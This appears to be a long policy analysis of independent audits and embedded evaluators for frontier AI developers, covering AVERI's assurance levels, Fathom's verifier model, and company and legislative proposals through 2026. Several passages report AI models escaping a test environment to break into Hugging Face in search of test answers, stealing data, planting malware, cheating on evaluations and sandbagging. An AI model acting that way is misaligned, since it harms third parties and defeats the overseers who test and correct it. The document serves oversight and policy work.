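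Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected that such rules would make businesses hire auditors and lawyers instead of AI developers. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), she argued that voluntary frameworks were more adaptable and more effective. She had a point about adaptability, since testing methods were changing quickly and auditors had no settled criteria to apply. Her claim about effectiveness is harder to defend, because the White House's voluntary commitments gave outsiders no reliable way to check whether they were working.

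### How the industry described outside assessment

In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, described three functions outside assessors could serve.

The first is confirmation, in which assessors examine the developer's own work. They may rerun its tests, especially when a result falls just below a danger threshold, or review whether a test measures the right thing. They may also check the developer's whole argument for weak steps, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

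The second function, which the Forum calls robustness, is to test the developer's safety claims by other methods. Assessors may design their own tests or try to break through the safeguards as an attacker would. The Forum gave METR and Apollo Research as examples. The third function, supplementation, is extra help with the developer's own testing.

Confirmation comes closest to an independent audit, but the Forum acknowledged that it is hard. An assessor needs a nearly identical version of the model and the exact procedures, which developers may not want to share. A review of documents shows how safeguards are meant to work, which may differ from how they work in practice. The Forum also said that few organisations could do rigorous assessments and that the field lacked technical standards and sustainable funding.

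The Forum left most of the important decisions to developers, who would use outside assessors "where appropriate" and choose the timing and depth of the assessments. Assessors would get "only the minimum information necessary". The Forum did not call for publishing their findings or propose what should happen if an assessor thought a model was unsafe to release. It allowed sufficiently independent employees to do some of the open-ended testing, which makes that part of "third-party assessment" a kind of internal review. It described its members' current practices rather than setting a standard for them. Its scope excluded auditing in general and checks on legal compliance.

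### Where things stood at the end of 2025

Outside testing before release had become familiar at a few companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 13 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to November 2025. METR produced ten of them in partnership with developers, all on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without their developers' involvement. METR took no payment, though companies gave it free use of their models. Together with the government tests, this work is good evidence that developers can let outsiders examine an unreleased model without giving up their secrets or abandoning the launch.

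The tests gave outsiders no say in whether a model was released. METR tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, but OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decided that the model fell below the company's "High" risk thresholds, according to OpenAI. A developer could offer testers less time with the next model, or stop inviting them, without breaking any law on outside testing. METR staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on evaluators' independence, access and transparency (METR, 2025), but developers were free to ignore it.

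METR had begun to check companies' reasoning as well as their models. In autumn 2025 it reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. This review was closer to an audit than anything in the White House commitments. METR returned to OpenAI in 2026 to investigate the company's own agents, but it still needed developers' permission for such work.

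## Which organisations turned the idea into a programme?

By early 2026, two American nonprofits were turning the general case for outside checks into detailed plans. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on what an audit of a frontier developer should contain. Fathom promotes laws under which governments would license private bodies to verify AI systems, and also helps fund AVERI.

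### AVERI and its donors

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after seven years there. In Kahn's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), he says AI companies "kind of write their own rules" because nobody forces them to work with outside experts. He co-founded AVERI in 2025 and launched it publicly in January 2026.

AVERI is a think tank and does not plan to sell audits, but it intends to run a few pilot projects with companies and is building tools for auditors. Brundage expects accounting firms, testing firms and startups to do the routine work. An audit team might combine people from an established audit firm, a security firm that tests computer systems by attacking them, an AI safety nonprofit and a university.

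AVERI staff helped write AEF-1, the evaluators' standard on independence and access. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard". He wants a "gold standard" that would settle practical matters, such as when auditors may see how a company trained a model and whether they must do so on the company's premises. His colleague Sean McGregor has released BenchRisk, a method for judging the quality of AI tests. An auditor could use it to report how good a company's confidential tests are without revealing the questions.

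By its launch AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff and two years of work. Besides Fathom, the donors include Halcyon Futures, Coefficient Giving, the Good Forever Foundation, Sympatico Ventures, the AI Underwriting Company, and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator. No donor provides a majority of the money.

AVERI takes no cash from frontier developers but accepts API credits, which let it use their models for free, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have all offered credits. AVERI also accepts personal donations from current and former employees of AI companies, as long as they are not executives. So no developer pays AVERI's salaries, but its research may come to rely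 on credits that a developer could withdraw.

Among the donors, the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer specialising in AI, has the most obvious commercial interest. Brundage told Kahn that the company values audits for checking compliance with the standards it is writing. Audits would also give insurers the data they need to price AI risks, which would let them sell a new product. Two of the company's staff co-wrote the January 2026 paper, which recommends that governments require frontier developers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks when they bid for public contracts. An insurer has a better reason than a developer to want accurate audits, because it pays when something goes wrong. But it may care more about harms it can insure than about catastrophes too large for any insurer to cover.

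Brundage expects demand for audits to come from private business as well as from law. Large customers might insist on an audit before buying a model, and investors might want one before making a large investment. Shareholders could sue a publicly traded AI company that had no auditor if an accident made its share price fall sharply.

### Why audit the whole company?

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the paper published with the launch, gives auditors two tasks: verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. If auditors only verified claims, a developer could make its audit easier by claiming less. Both tasks depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Brundage and colleagues count a system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, and they mainly have in mind companies that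 keep their model weights private.

The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The researchers tested this list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. The list covered every incident except those that did little harm or did not involve frontier AI. The researchers deliberately left out slower changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

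They argue that an auditor can be right about one model and still mislead people about the company. They call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen.

- The auditors examine the company's best-known product and miss a riskier internal model.
- The company changes the software around the model after the audit, so the findings no longer hold even though the weights are the same.
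- Each part is safe by itself, but the combination is not. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when software breaks the work into many small steps.
- The public product is secure, but the servers that hold the weights are not.

To avoid these errors, auditors would study computing hardware and governance as well as models. Records of a company's chip use can reveal a large training run that the company did not mention. Interviews can show who wrote a safety document and whether they were under pressure to approve a launch.

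Events later in 2026 supported this argument. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test environment, and auditors who examined only released products would have had little reason to look there. But auditing a whole company is much harder than testing a model, and there is no agreed method for combining findings about software, chips and office culture into one judgement. Brundage and colleagues list this problem as a subject for research.

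### The four AI Assurance Levels

The levels grade how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, not how safe the company is. An audit at one of the higher levels could therefore show, with little doubt, that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they still take on trust | Feasible when? (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and its written reasoning; some internal information about that system | Most of what the company tells them | Already |
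| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Important systems with all safeguards removed; samples of training and test logs; full safety arguments; records of decisions and past incidents | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of every model, the training data, and any process, decision or relevant employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
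| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records from the computing infrastructure and short-notice visits to buildings | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat or broken well-studied encryption | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

At AAL-1, a small team runs its own private tests, tries to get past the safeguards and asks key staff who is responsible for what. The team can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious contradictions between a company's policies and its documents. A typical finding would be that the team saw no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at this level. They acknowledge that some other professions would not call such limited work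 an audit.

At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, which can reveal whether it published only flattering results. They use the model's internals to look for "sandbagging", which is deliberate underperformance on a test. They also compare statistical signatures to confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They could report, for instance, that they had reproduced the company's tests and that the company had followed its own release rule. This level calls for accredited auditors, but the field did not yet have an accreditation programme, so the same paper recommends creating one.

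An AAL-3 audit resembles permanent supervision. Auditors watch major decisions as the company makes them, can read internal messages about safety, and use automated monitoring to detect undisclosed training. They should catch most attempts to conceal problems. The company could no longer pay the auditors directly, and an oversight body would receive their full reports and could inspect their work.

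AAL-4 borrows from arms control. Several audit teams would work independently, make unannounced inspections and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Employees could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. These measures are meant to satisfy someone who assumes that the company will cheat whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues suggest that China and the United States might need this much certainty to trust each other's compliance with a safety agreement. Governments would probably have to take part. An AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit could cost several million dollars a year.

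The researchers recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as companies that have released a system within three months of the best at some point in the past year. The newest systems are the least understood and may be the most dangerous, which justifies a more expensive audit. The minimum should apply widely because audits cost money, so a careless company that skipped them would gain an advantage over a careful one.

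This minimum is low, though. The researchers describe AAL-1 as the highest level of existing practice, so their recommendation would mostly extend what METR and a few others already do to companies that have avoided it. That would be useful, but auditors at this level largely accept the company's word about its training and internal tools. METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max depended on such assurances. The original complaint was that outsiders have to trust what developers tell them, and audits begin to address it only at AAL-2.

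### Can people who disagree about AI agree on audits?

The paper has 48 authors from 27 organisations. None of the organisations is a frontier developer, whereas OpenAI staff helped write the 2020 report. The authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers to warn about catastrophic risks from AI, and Dean Ball, who doubts that conventional regulation can handle the technology. Others work at METR, Apollo Research, the product-testing firm UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. They know the subject well, and their employers would probably get more work if audits became common.

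According to a note on the first page, only Brundage, as corresponding author, necessarily endorses every claim, and no author speaks for an employer. The author list is good evidence that people with different politics were willing to work out how audits might function, but it does not show that 27 organisations support AAL-2.

Brundage thinks that much wider agreement is possible. In his launch post he calls frontier AI auditing a "no-brainer", and his argument runs roughly like this:

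1. AI is either a "normal technology", as important as electricity or the internet, or something more dangerous.
2. Normal technologies that can hurt people get outside checks. Independent laboratories test electrical products, and a whole industry protects credit card details online. The people who built these industries did not think that electricity would end the world. They wanted to make products that customers could trust.
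3. AI gets much less outside scrutiny than other technologies, including some that could kill far fewer people in a single accident.
4. So even someone who considers AI normal should want more outside checks than exist today.
5. Someone who considers AI more dangerous than electricity has a stronger reason to want them.
6. In neither case does it make sense to let companies judge their own safety and security.

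The argument is persuasive within its limits, because people can accept it without changing their minds about the risk of extinction. The claim about scrutiny is the least carefully supported. Brundage asked several AI systems to score technologies by how much outside scrutiny they receive, and he told readers not to take the details too seriously. The paper gives better evidence by comparing AI testing with established practice in aviation, food safety, computer security and accounting.

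A sceptic could also accept every step and still reject audits of whole companies. Laboratories can test a battery without interviewing the manufacturer's board, because people understand how batteries catch fire and have agreed on how to check. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology might therefore want tests of each finished product, such as a medical assistant or a driverless car, rather than years of access to the developer. The paper argues that products built on a model inherit its faults, so one thorough audit of the developer can improve many products. That is reasonable for faults in the model, but it won't satisfy someone whose main worry is how a particular hospital uses the model.

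People who agree that AI developers should be audited may want very different audits. According to the paper, no single kind of audit can serve every purpose equally well. A business choosing a supplier might be content with AAL-1, while a government that fears a rival's secret training run would need AAL-4.

### The origins of Fathom's model

While AVERI concentrated on the audit itself, Fathom started by asking who should have authority over AI companies. Its answer originated in a 2017 book by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. She developed the idea for AI with Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later at Anthropic. They called it a "regulatory market" and first circulated their proposal in December 2019, a few months before Brundage and colleagues discussed it in their 2020 report.

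Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which a law journal published in updated form in 2026, sets out two problems. Governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI and keep them up to date. When they leave the details to industry standards bodies, private engineers end up making political choices. This matters little for screw threads, but a standard for "bias" in hiring software requires deciding what counts as fair. The standard may also leave that question open. Under one international standard for managing AI, a company has to adopt objectives such as fairness but decides for itself what they mean.

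In their version of the market, a government might set a maximum accident rate for driverless cars. It would license several private regulators that could show their methods kept accidents below that rate, and every car company would have to hire one. A company could switch to a cheaper or more convenient regulator, but in theory it couldn't find a more lenient one, because any regulator that missed the target would lose its licence.

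The theory works best when officials can count the outcome, as they can with car crashes. They can't wait to see how many biological attacks a model enables, so Hadfield and Clark suggest a different test for that risk. A government-appointed expert group would license only those testing firms whose work gives "high confidence" that a model does not help terrorists make biological weapons. The experts would have to decide what "high confidence" means and revise that decision as methods improved. This is workable, but it returns to government much of the technical judgement that the market was supposed to supply.

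Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) recognises that private regulators could become too friendly with the companies that pay them. It treats credit rating agencies, which played a part in the 2008 financial crisis, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as warnings. It finds more encouraging lessons in private certification of medical devices and in Britain's system of approved regulators for lawyers.

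Hadfield and Clark would have required companies to submit to a private regulator. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposed a voluntary system with an incentive to join. Developers that earned a certificate from a licensed private body would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing their models. The body could withdraw this protection if a developer broke its rules.

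LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* credits Fathom with turning Ball's idea into model legislation. The idea and the legislation probably developed together, because a similar California bill, SB 813, already existed in March 2025, shortly before Ball's paper appeared.

### How an independent verification organisation would work

Fathom calls its private verifiers independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* was written while Congress was debating a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. It presents IVOs as a way for states to act without producing dozens of conflicting rulebooks. States could recognise one another's certificates, as they do with driving licences, and a federal agency could later take over setting goals.

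Fathom's *Behind the Scenes of an Independent Verification Organization (IVO)* describes a role-playing exercise in which participants worked through two cases. In one, a chatbot encouraged users to harm themselves, and in the other, an AI system wrote computer code with security flaws. If a state wanted to prevent the first problem under Fathom's model, a public authority would define the outcome it wanted and license several IVOs staffed by experts independent of the industry. Each IVO would then work out how to measure that outcome. One might run thousands of simulated conversations with a distressed user, some lasting hours, and set a maximum failure rate. A chatbot company that wanted a certificate would choose an IVO and submit its product.

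A company that passed would get a seal of approval to show customers and some legal protection. One option in Fathom's *Approach* is a "rebuttable presumption" of compliance. If a family sued over a death, the court would assume that the company had met the required standard unless the family proved otherwise. A weaker option would let the company use its certificate as evidence and leave the court to decide how much weight to give it.

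The first version of SB 813 went much further, giving companies immunity from civil claims for harm caused by a certified model, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains. Strong protection attracts more companies, but it leaves injured people without recourse if the verifier made a mistake. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a later version separated ordinary AI auditors, who would check minimum legal requirements, from IVOs, which would assess whether a system was substantially safer than the law required. The bill failed, though Connecticut has since authorised a pilot.

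The main objection is that a developer would usually choose and pay its own verifier. LawAI argues that this gives verifiers a financial reason to keep their standards low. It would prefer to make developers buy liability insurance, because insurers lose their own money when they misjudge a risk. Hadfield and Clark would rely on the threat of losing a licence to stop verifiers from lowering their standards. Officials might notice if one verifier's customers had unusually many common problems, such as insecure code, but a verifier that was lax about rare disasters could keep its licence for years before anyone found out.

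Fathom has since moved closer to Hadfield and Clark on whether verification should be compulsory. In 2025 it described IVOs as voluntary. By June 2026 it was arguing, in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, and voluntary for harm to individuals and property. It also conceded that competition between verifiers suits the voluntary part better.

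Fathom also wants IVOs to test the models themselves, with their own methods, as well as confirm that a company has told the truth. It calls this an "independent crash-test". AVERI's audits include testing too, but focus more on the company's records, staff and security. Even a good crash test might miss a plan to use an unsafe model internally, while a good review of records might miss a fault that the company's own testers had never thought to look for.

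### Fathom's evidence of agreement

In a June 2026 article, Fathom announced "real convergence" on independent verification among lawmakers and AI companies, including Google DeepMind. Its evidence about Google DeepMind was a podcast interview in which Owen Larter, a policy executive there, favoured "a fluid, dynamic, standards-based approach to governance". Someone could hold that view and still oppose independent verification. Fathom had stronger evidence about Anthropic, which had called for qualified outside evaluators. Fathom also acknowledged that the proposals differ on who should choose the verifier and whether anyone could block a release.

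Fathom advocates independent verification, and many of the people it agrees with are its partners. Its president, Bri Treece, co-wrote the January 2026 paper and advises AVERI. Hadfield and Ball also advise AVERI, and Hadfield gave the opening talk at a workshop on IVOs that Fathom held in February 2026. Fathom's *Partnerships* lists AVERI, the model-testing group Transluce and the AI insurance firm Armilla. Fathom refuses donations from corporations, including AI developers, so industry money is not buying this support. But these ties make Fathom, AVERI, Hadfield and Ball closer to one coalition than to four separate sources of support for independent verification.

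A 2025 letter is better evidence that the idea appeals to people who usually disagree. Fathom's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* (2025) lists Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories supporting SB 813, along with Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Politico's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* notes that Hammond had been an early critic of SB 1047, a more far-reaching California AI bill, the year before. Fathom organised the letter, but Hammond's earlier opposition did not depend on Fathom. However, the scheme that won him over was voluntary, and the version before lawmakers at the time offered certified companies immunity from lawsuits.

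## What led AI companies to call for outside audits in 2026?

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed that American law should require outside checks on frontier developers. This was weeks before the public learned that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, so the summer's incidents did not cause the companies' support for audits. The incidents did change what the companies were willing to do themselves. By November, both had gone from asking Congress for possible future rules to signing up outside evaluators to work more closely with them.

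### OpenAI's proposals in May and June

On 29 May OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which advises outsiders who test its models. It concerns model evaluations rather than audits, and OpenAI did not call for any legal requirement. The main advice is to take care with the "harness", the software that gives a model tools, memory and chances to try again. Testers can miss a dangerous ability if the harness is poor or the limit on tokens (short pieces of text) is too low. When Britain's AI Security Institute raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million, models' performance on simulated hacking tasks improved by up to 59% and was still rising.

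Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle software tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but lowered the figure to about six hours after discounting successes that involved cheating. OpenAI wanted every report to explain which claim a test was meant to support and how the testers had checked for such distortions.

OpenAI promised testers guidance on getting the strongest performance from its models, and access to records of the models' reasoning where testers needed them to detect deception. In return, it asked testers to include at least a baseline run in Codex, its coding agent. Most of this advice would make a test more likely to reveal a dangerous ability, even though OpenAI has a conflict of interest in helping to write the rules for its own examination.

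Four days later, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed a federal law with several kinds of outside check:

- Large frontier developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were following the law and their own safety frameworks.
- CAISI would test the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty.
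- Organisations certified by CAISI would periodically examine matters that a test before release can miss, such as security and powerful models used only inside the company. They would also measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI.

Fathom called OpenAI's the weakest of the June proposals on independence, because developers would choose their own auditors instead of using evaluators licensed by the government. That criticism is fair for the annual audit, but it overlooks the periodic assessments, for which OpenAI wanted government-certified assessors, although it didn't specify who would choose and pay them.

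In return, OpenAI asked Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks once the federal system was in place. It did not ask for immunity from lawsuits, and it wrote that liability rules should not provide "blanket safe harbors". The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes that the blueprint came out the day after a White House executive order on frontier AI, in the same week that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met congressional leaders. California, New York and Illinois were already developing their own rules. A developer facing several sets of state rules has a practical reason to prefer one national audit, whatever it thinks of audits.

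### Anthropic asks for evaluators and a power to block

Anthropic's proposal followed about a week later. The independent evaluation section of its Advanced AI Framework begins with "Self-assessment is not enough" (Anthropic, 2026). The company explained its reasons in a summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious security flaws that year, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic had supported state laws requiring developers to describe their safety practices publicly, but it now believed that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient".

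The duties would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a report at least every six months on four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, use the company's best models and question the company. The evaluator would then publish a review of whether the analysis was rigorous, whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the company about the level of risk.

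An evaluator in this position would work largely from the company's own analysis and have no stated right to search its records. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report was similar, and Brundage and colleagues placed that review at the lowest of their four audit levels.

Anthropic went further on enforcement and wanted governments to be able to block or deter models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Under one option, an agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models if a developer skipped the evaluation, used an evaluator that was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. The agency could do the same if the evaluator found that a significant risk remained despite the safeguards.

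The framework also addresses "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. Agencies could rate evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning and assign the best ones to developers at random. Anthropic admitted that a mature body of independent evaluators did not yet exist, and thought a government agency might eventually evaluate developers instead.

In return, Anthropic mainly wanted limits on the regulator. Under its proposal, the agency might need a court's approval to impose a penalty, and it could not act on its own opinion of a model's risk. Anthropic took a narrower position on state laws than OpenAI did. It said Congress should override them only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal, and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits.

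Some of this would have required little change from Anthropic. METR was already reviewing its risk reports, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary safety framework, covers how to select outside reviewers and what access to give them. A law requiring published reviews would have made competitors do what Anthropic was doing by choice. Random assignment of reviewers and a power to block releases would have put new constraints on Anthropic too.

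### Google DeepMind and the idea of a FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body in a July essay. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. He wrote that AI's rapid progress required a "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" approach to testing (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

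By mid-September, leaders from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. CNN reported, in Rubio-Licht's summary, that Hassabis's essay had prompted the talks and that they had begun before that month's public alarm about AI safety.

Such a body would apply the same tests to competing companies, which a tester hired by one developer cannot guarantee. Its independence would depend on who governed and paid for it. In August, Freedman and Hadfield wrote in support of a bill called the FRONTIER Act and favoured oversight outside the labs "as opposed to an industry-run body".

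Google meanwhile let AVERI test its Gemini model on questions that Google could not see, in a pilot with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy technology. Developers almost never give evaluators a copy of a model, and evaluators who test it through the developer's servers normally have to reveal their questions. According to Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the pilot relied on restricted software and on hardware that could confirm what was running on it. The participants reported on 27 August that the pilot could not verify everything and that evaluators still had to trust Google on some points. Although the pilot was small, it is stronger evidence of what Google would accept than an essay about a future institution.

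### How the summer's incidents changed the debate

Fortune (2026) reported that the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July, involved the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system. The models were looking for the answers to a test they were taking. Anthropic then found incidents in its own records in which its models had stolen data from one company and planted malicious software at another. By 8 August, Freedman and Hadfield had added Meta to the list of companies with such incidents.

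They used these cases to argue for a legal duty. They wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic deserved credit for speaking up, but that a system that depends on companies volunteering bad news "is not a safety system". The lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI drew a similar lesson on 3 September, calling the incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

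Outside testers had problems too. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two of its external testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the boundaries of a hacking test. Because testers sometimes work with weakened safeguards, a badly contained outside test can cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. OpenAI said the incidents underlined the importance of working with third-party evaluators. In its June framework, Anthropic had already asked that anyone given access to less protected models maintain security to match.

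The Hugging Face break-in also exposed a weakness in the usual form of outside testing. Evaluators had mostly examined finished models shortly before release, but the break-in happened much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that no test of the final version could have caught it. Evaluators also learn little from such a test about how well a company monitors its internal models or responds when one misbehaves. Apollo wanted evaluators to work inside companies, with the same access as employees. It had begun preparing to do this work itself, so it stood to benefit, but its argument about timing holds regardless.

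Employees also put pressure on the companies. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter calling for the ability to slow AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Fortune that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause but were concerned about how the technology was advancing. The letter was about pace rather than audits, but if competitors agree to slow down, each needs a way to check that the others are keeping the agreement.

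### The offers of September

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, linked slower development to outside verification in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted to slow down because AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, as it increasingly helped to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He wanted every frontier company to act as though the incident had happened to it.

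Amodei's plan began with "embedded evaluators", outside experts with continuing, employee-like access to a company. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine both its models and how it trained them. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for competitors. Nolan (2026) covered the offer in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* on 12 September. Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. He asked for nothing in return for this step, but noted that a later agreement among companies to limit the pace of progress would need government support because parts of it were legally difficult.

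Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also acknowledged a limit of the company's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages. "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit," he wrote, in a passage that Brittney Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. This is the basic argument for independent audits, which Anthropic itself would face.

Amodei compared the evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison slightly overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank supervisor works for the state and cannot be removed by the bank, while Anthropic's evaluators would be there at the company's invitation.

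In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) granted that Amodei's concern was genuine but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on the pace of development could benefit the company in the lead. This objection is stronger against the coordinated slowdown than against the embedded evaluators, since Anthropic agreed to admit evaluators before any other company had to.

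Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also take in outside evaluators with employee-level access. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that his company was very supportive of the approach, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). His statement did not commit Microsoft to letting evaluators in by a particular date.

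Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, the developer formerly called xAI, welcomed Amodei's plan and added a proposal. According to Rubio-Licht, he wanted his main American competitors, including Meta, and a few leading Chinese developers to let rivals test their models before release. Rivals have the skill and the motive to find faults, but they are not independent auditors, because each could gain from delaying a competitor's product and they might agree to go easy on one another.

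Meta is the least documented of the large American developers on this question. When evaluators responded to the offers later that week, they cited posts by Amodei, Musk, Altman, Hassabis and Nadella, but none from Meta.

### Which parts of the FRONTIER Act did OpenAI support?

On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers in Washington that the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives. The part he endorsed would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Some coverage described OpenAI as backing the whole act, which also includes a system of licensed verifiers, but that goes beyond what Lehane is reported to have said.

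CBS News described this as the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment, although the company had asked for a federal audit law in June. Its support for a provision in an actual bill was new, and Congress could pass that provision without granting all of OpenAI's other requests. Unlike Altman's pledge, the mandate would also bind OpenAI's largest competitors.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The missing tools she listed included standards for measurement, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the problems. Neither Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators nor Altman's promise included a rule to stop a release if the evaluators objected.

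### The evaluators' conditions

More than 100 people replied to the companies on 18 September in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The best-known signatory was Geoffrey Hinton. They welcomed the offers but set five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators must be independent and control what they write. Developers may not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings.
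2. Each developer should take in several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and to speak directly to the company's board. Redaction should follow a process with a time limit and protect only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
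4. Developers may not punish unwelcome findings with lawsuits, and evaluators need funding that will survive such findings.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

Several of these conditions address weaknesses in the terms under which METR tested OpenAI's models in 2025. For example, evaluators with the same access as a senior employee could check for themselves instead of relying on the company's assurances.

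The signatories came from both research traditions that had first argued for outside audits. Joy Buolamwini, who led *Gender Shades*, and Daniel Ho, a co-author of *Outsider Oversight*, signed alongside Miles Brundage and others who work on catastrophic risks, all as individuals. Several run organisations that could be hired as evaluators, so their support for embedding evaluators is unsurprising, but the conditions about payment and conflicts of interest would also restrict their own business. They wanted the arrangement to supplement, not replace, wider access for independent researchers.

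### What the companies had delivered by November

On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also named SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. It had already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

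Anthropic adopted some of the letter's principles. It wanted several evaluators and said they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. The letter's rule on evaluators' other business with the developer is stricter, and would exclude Accenture if it had other significant dealings with Anthropic.

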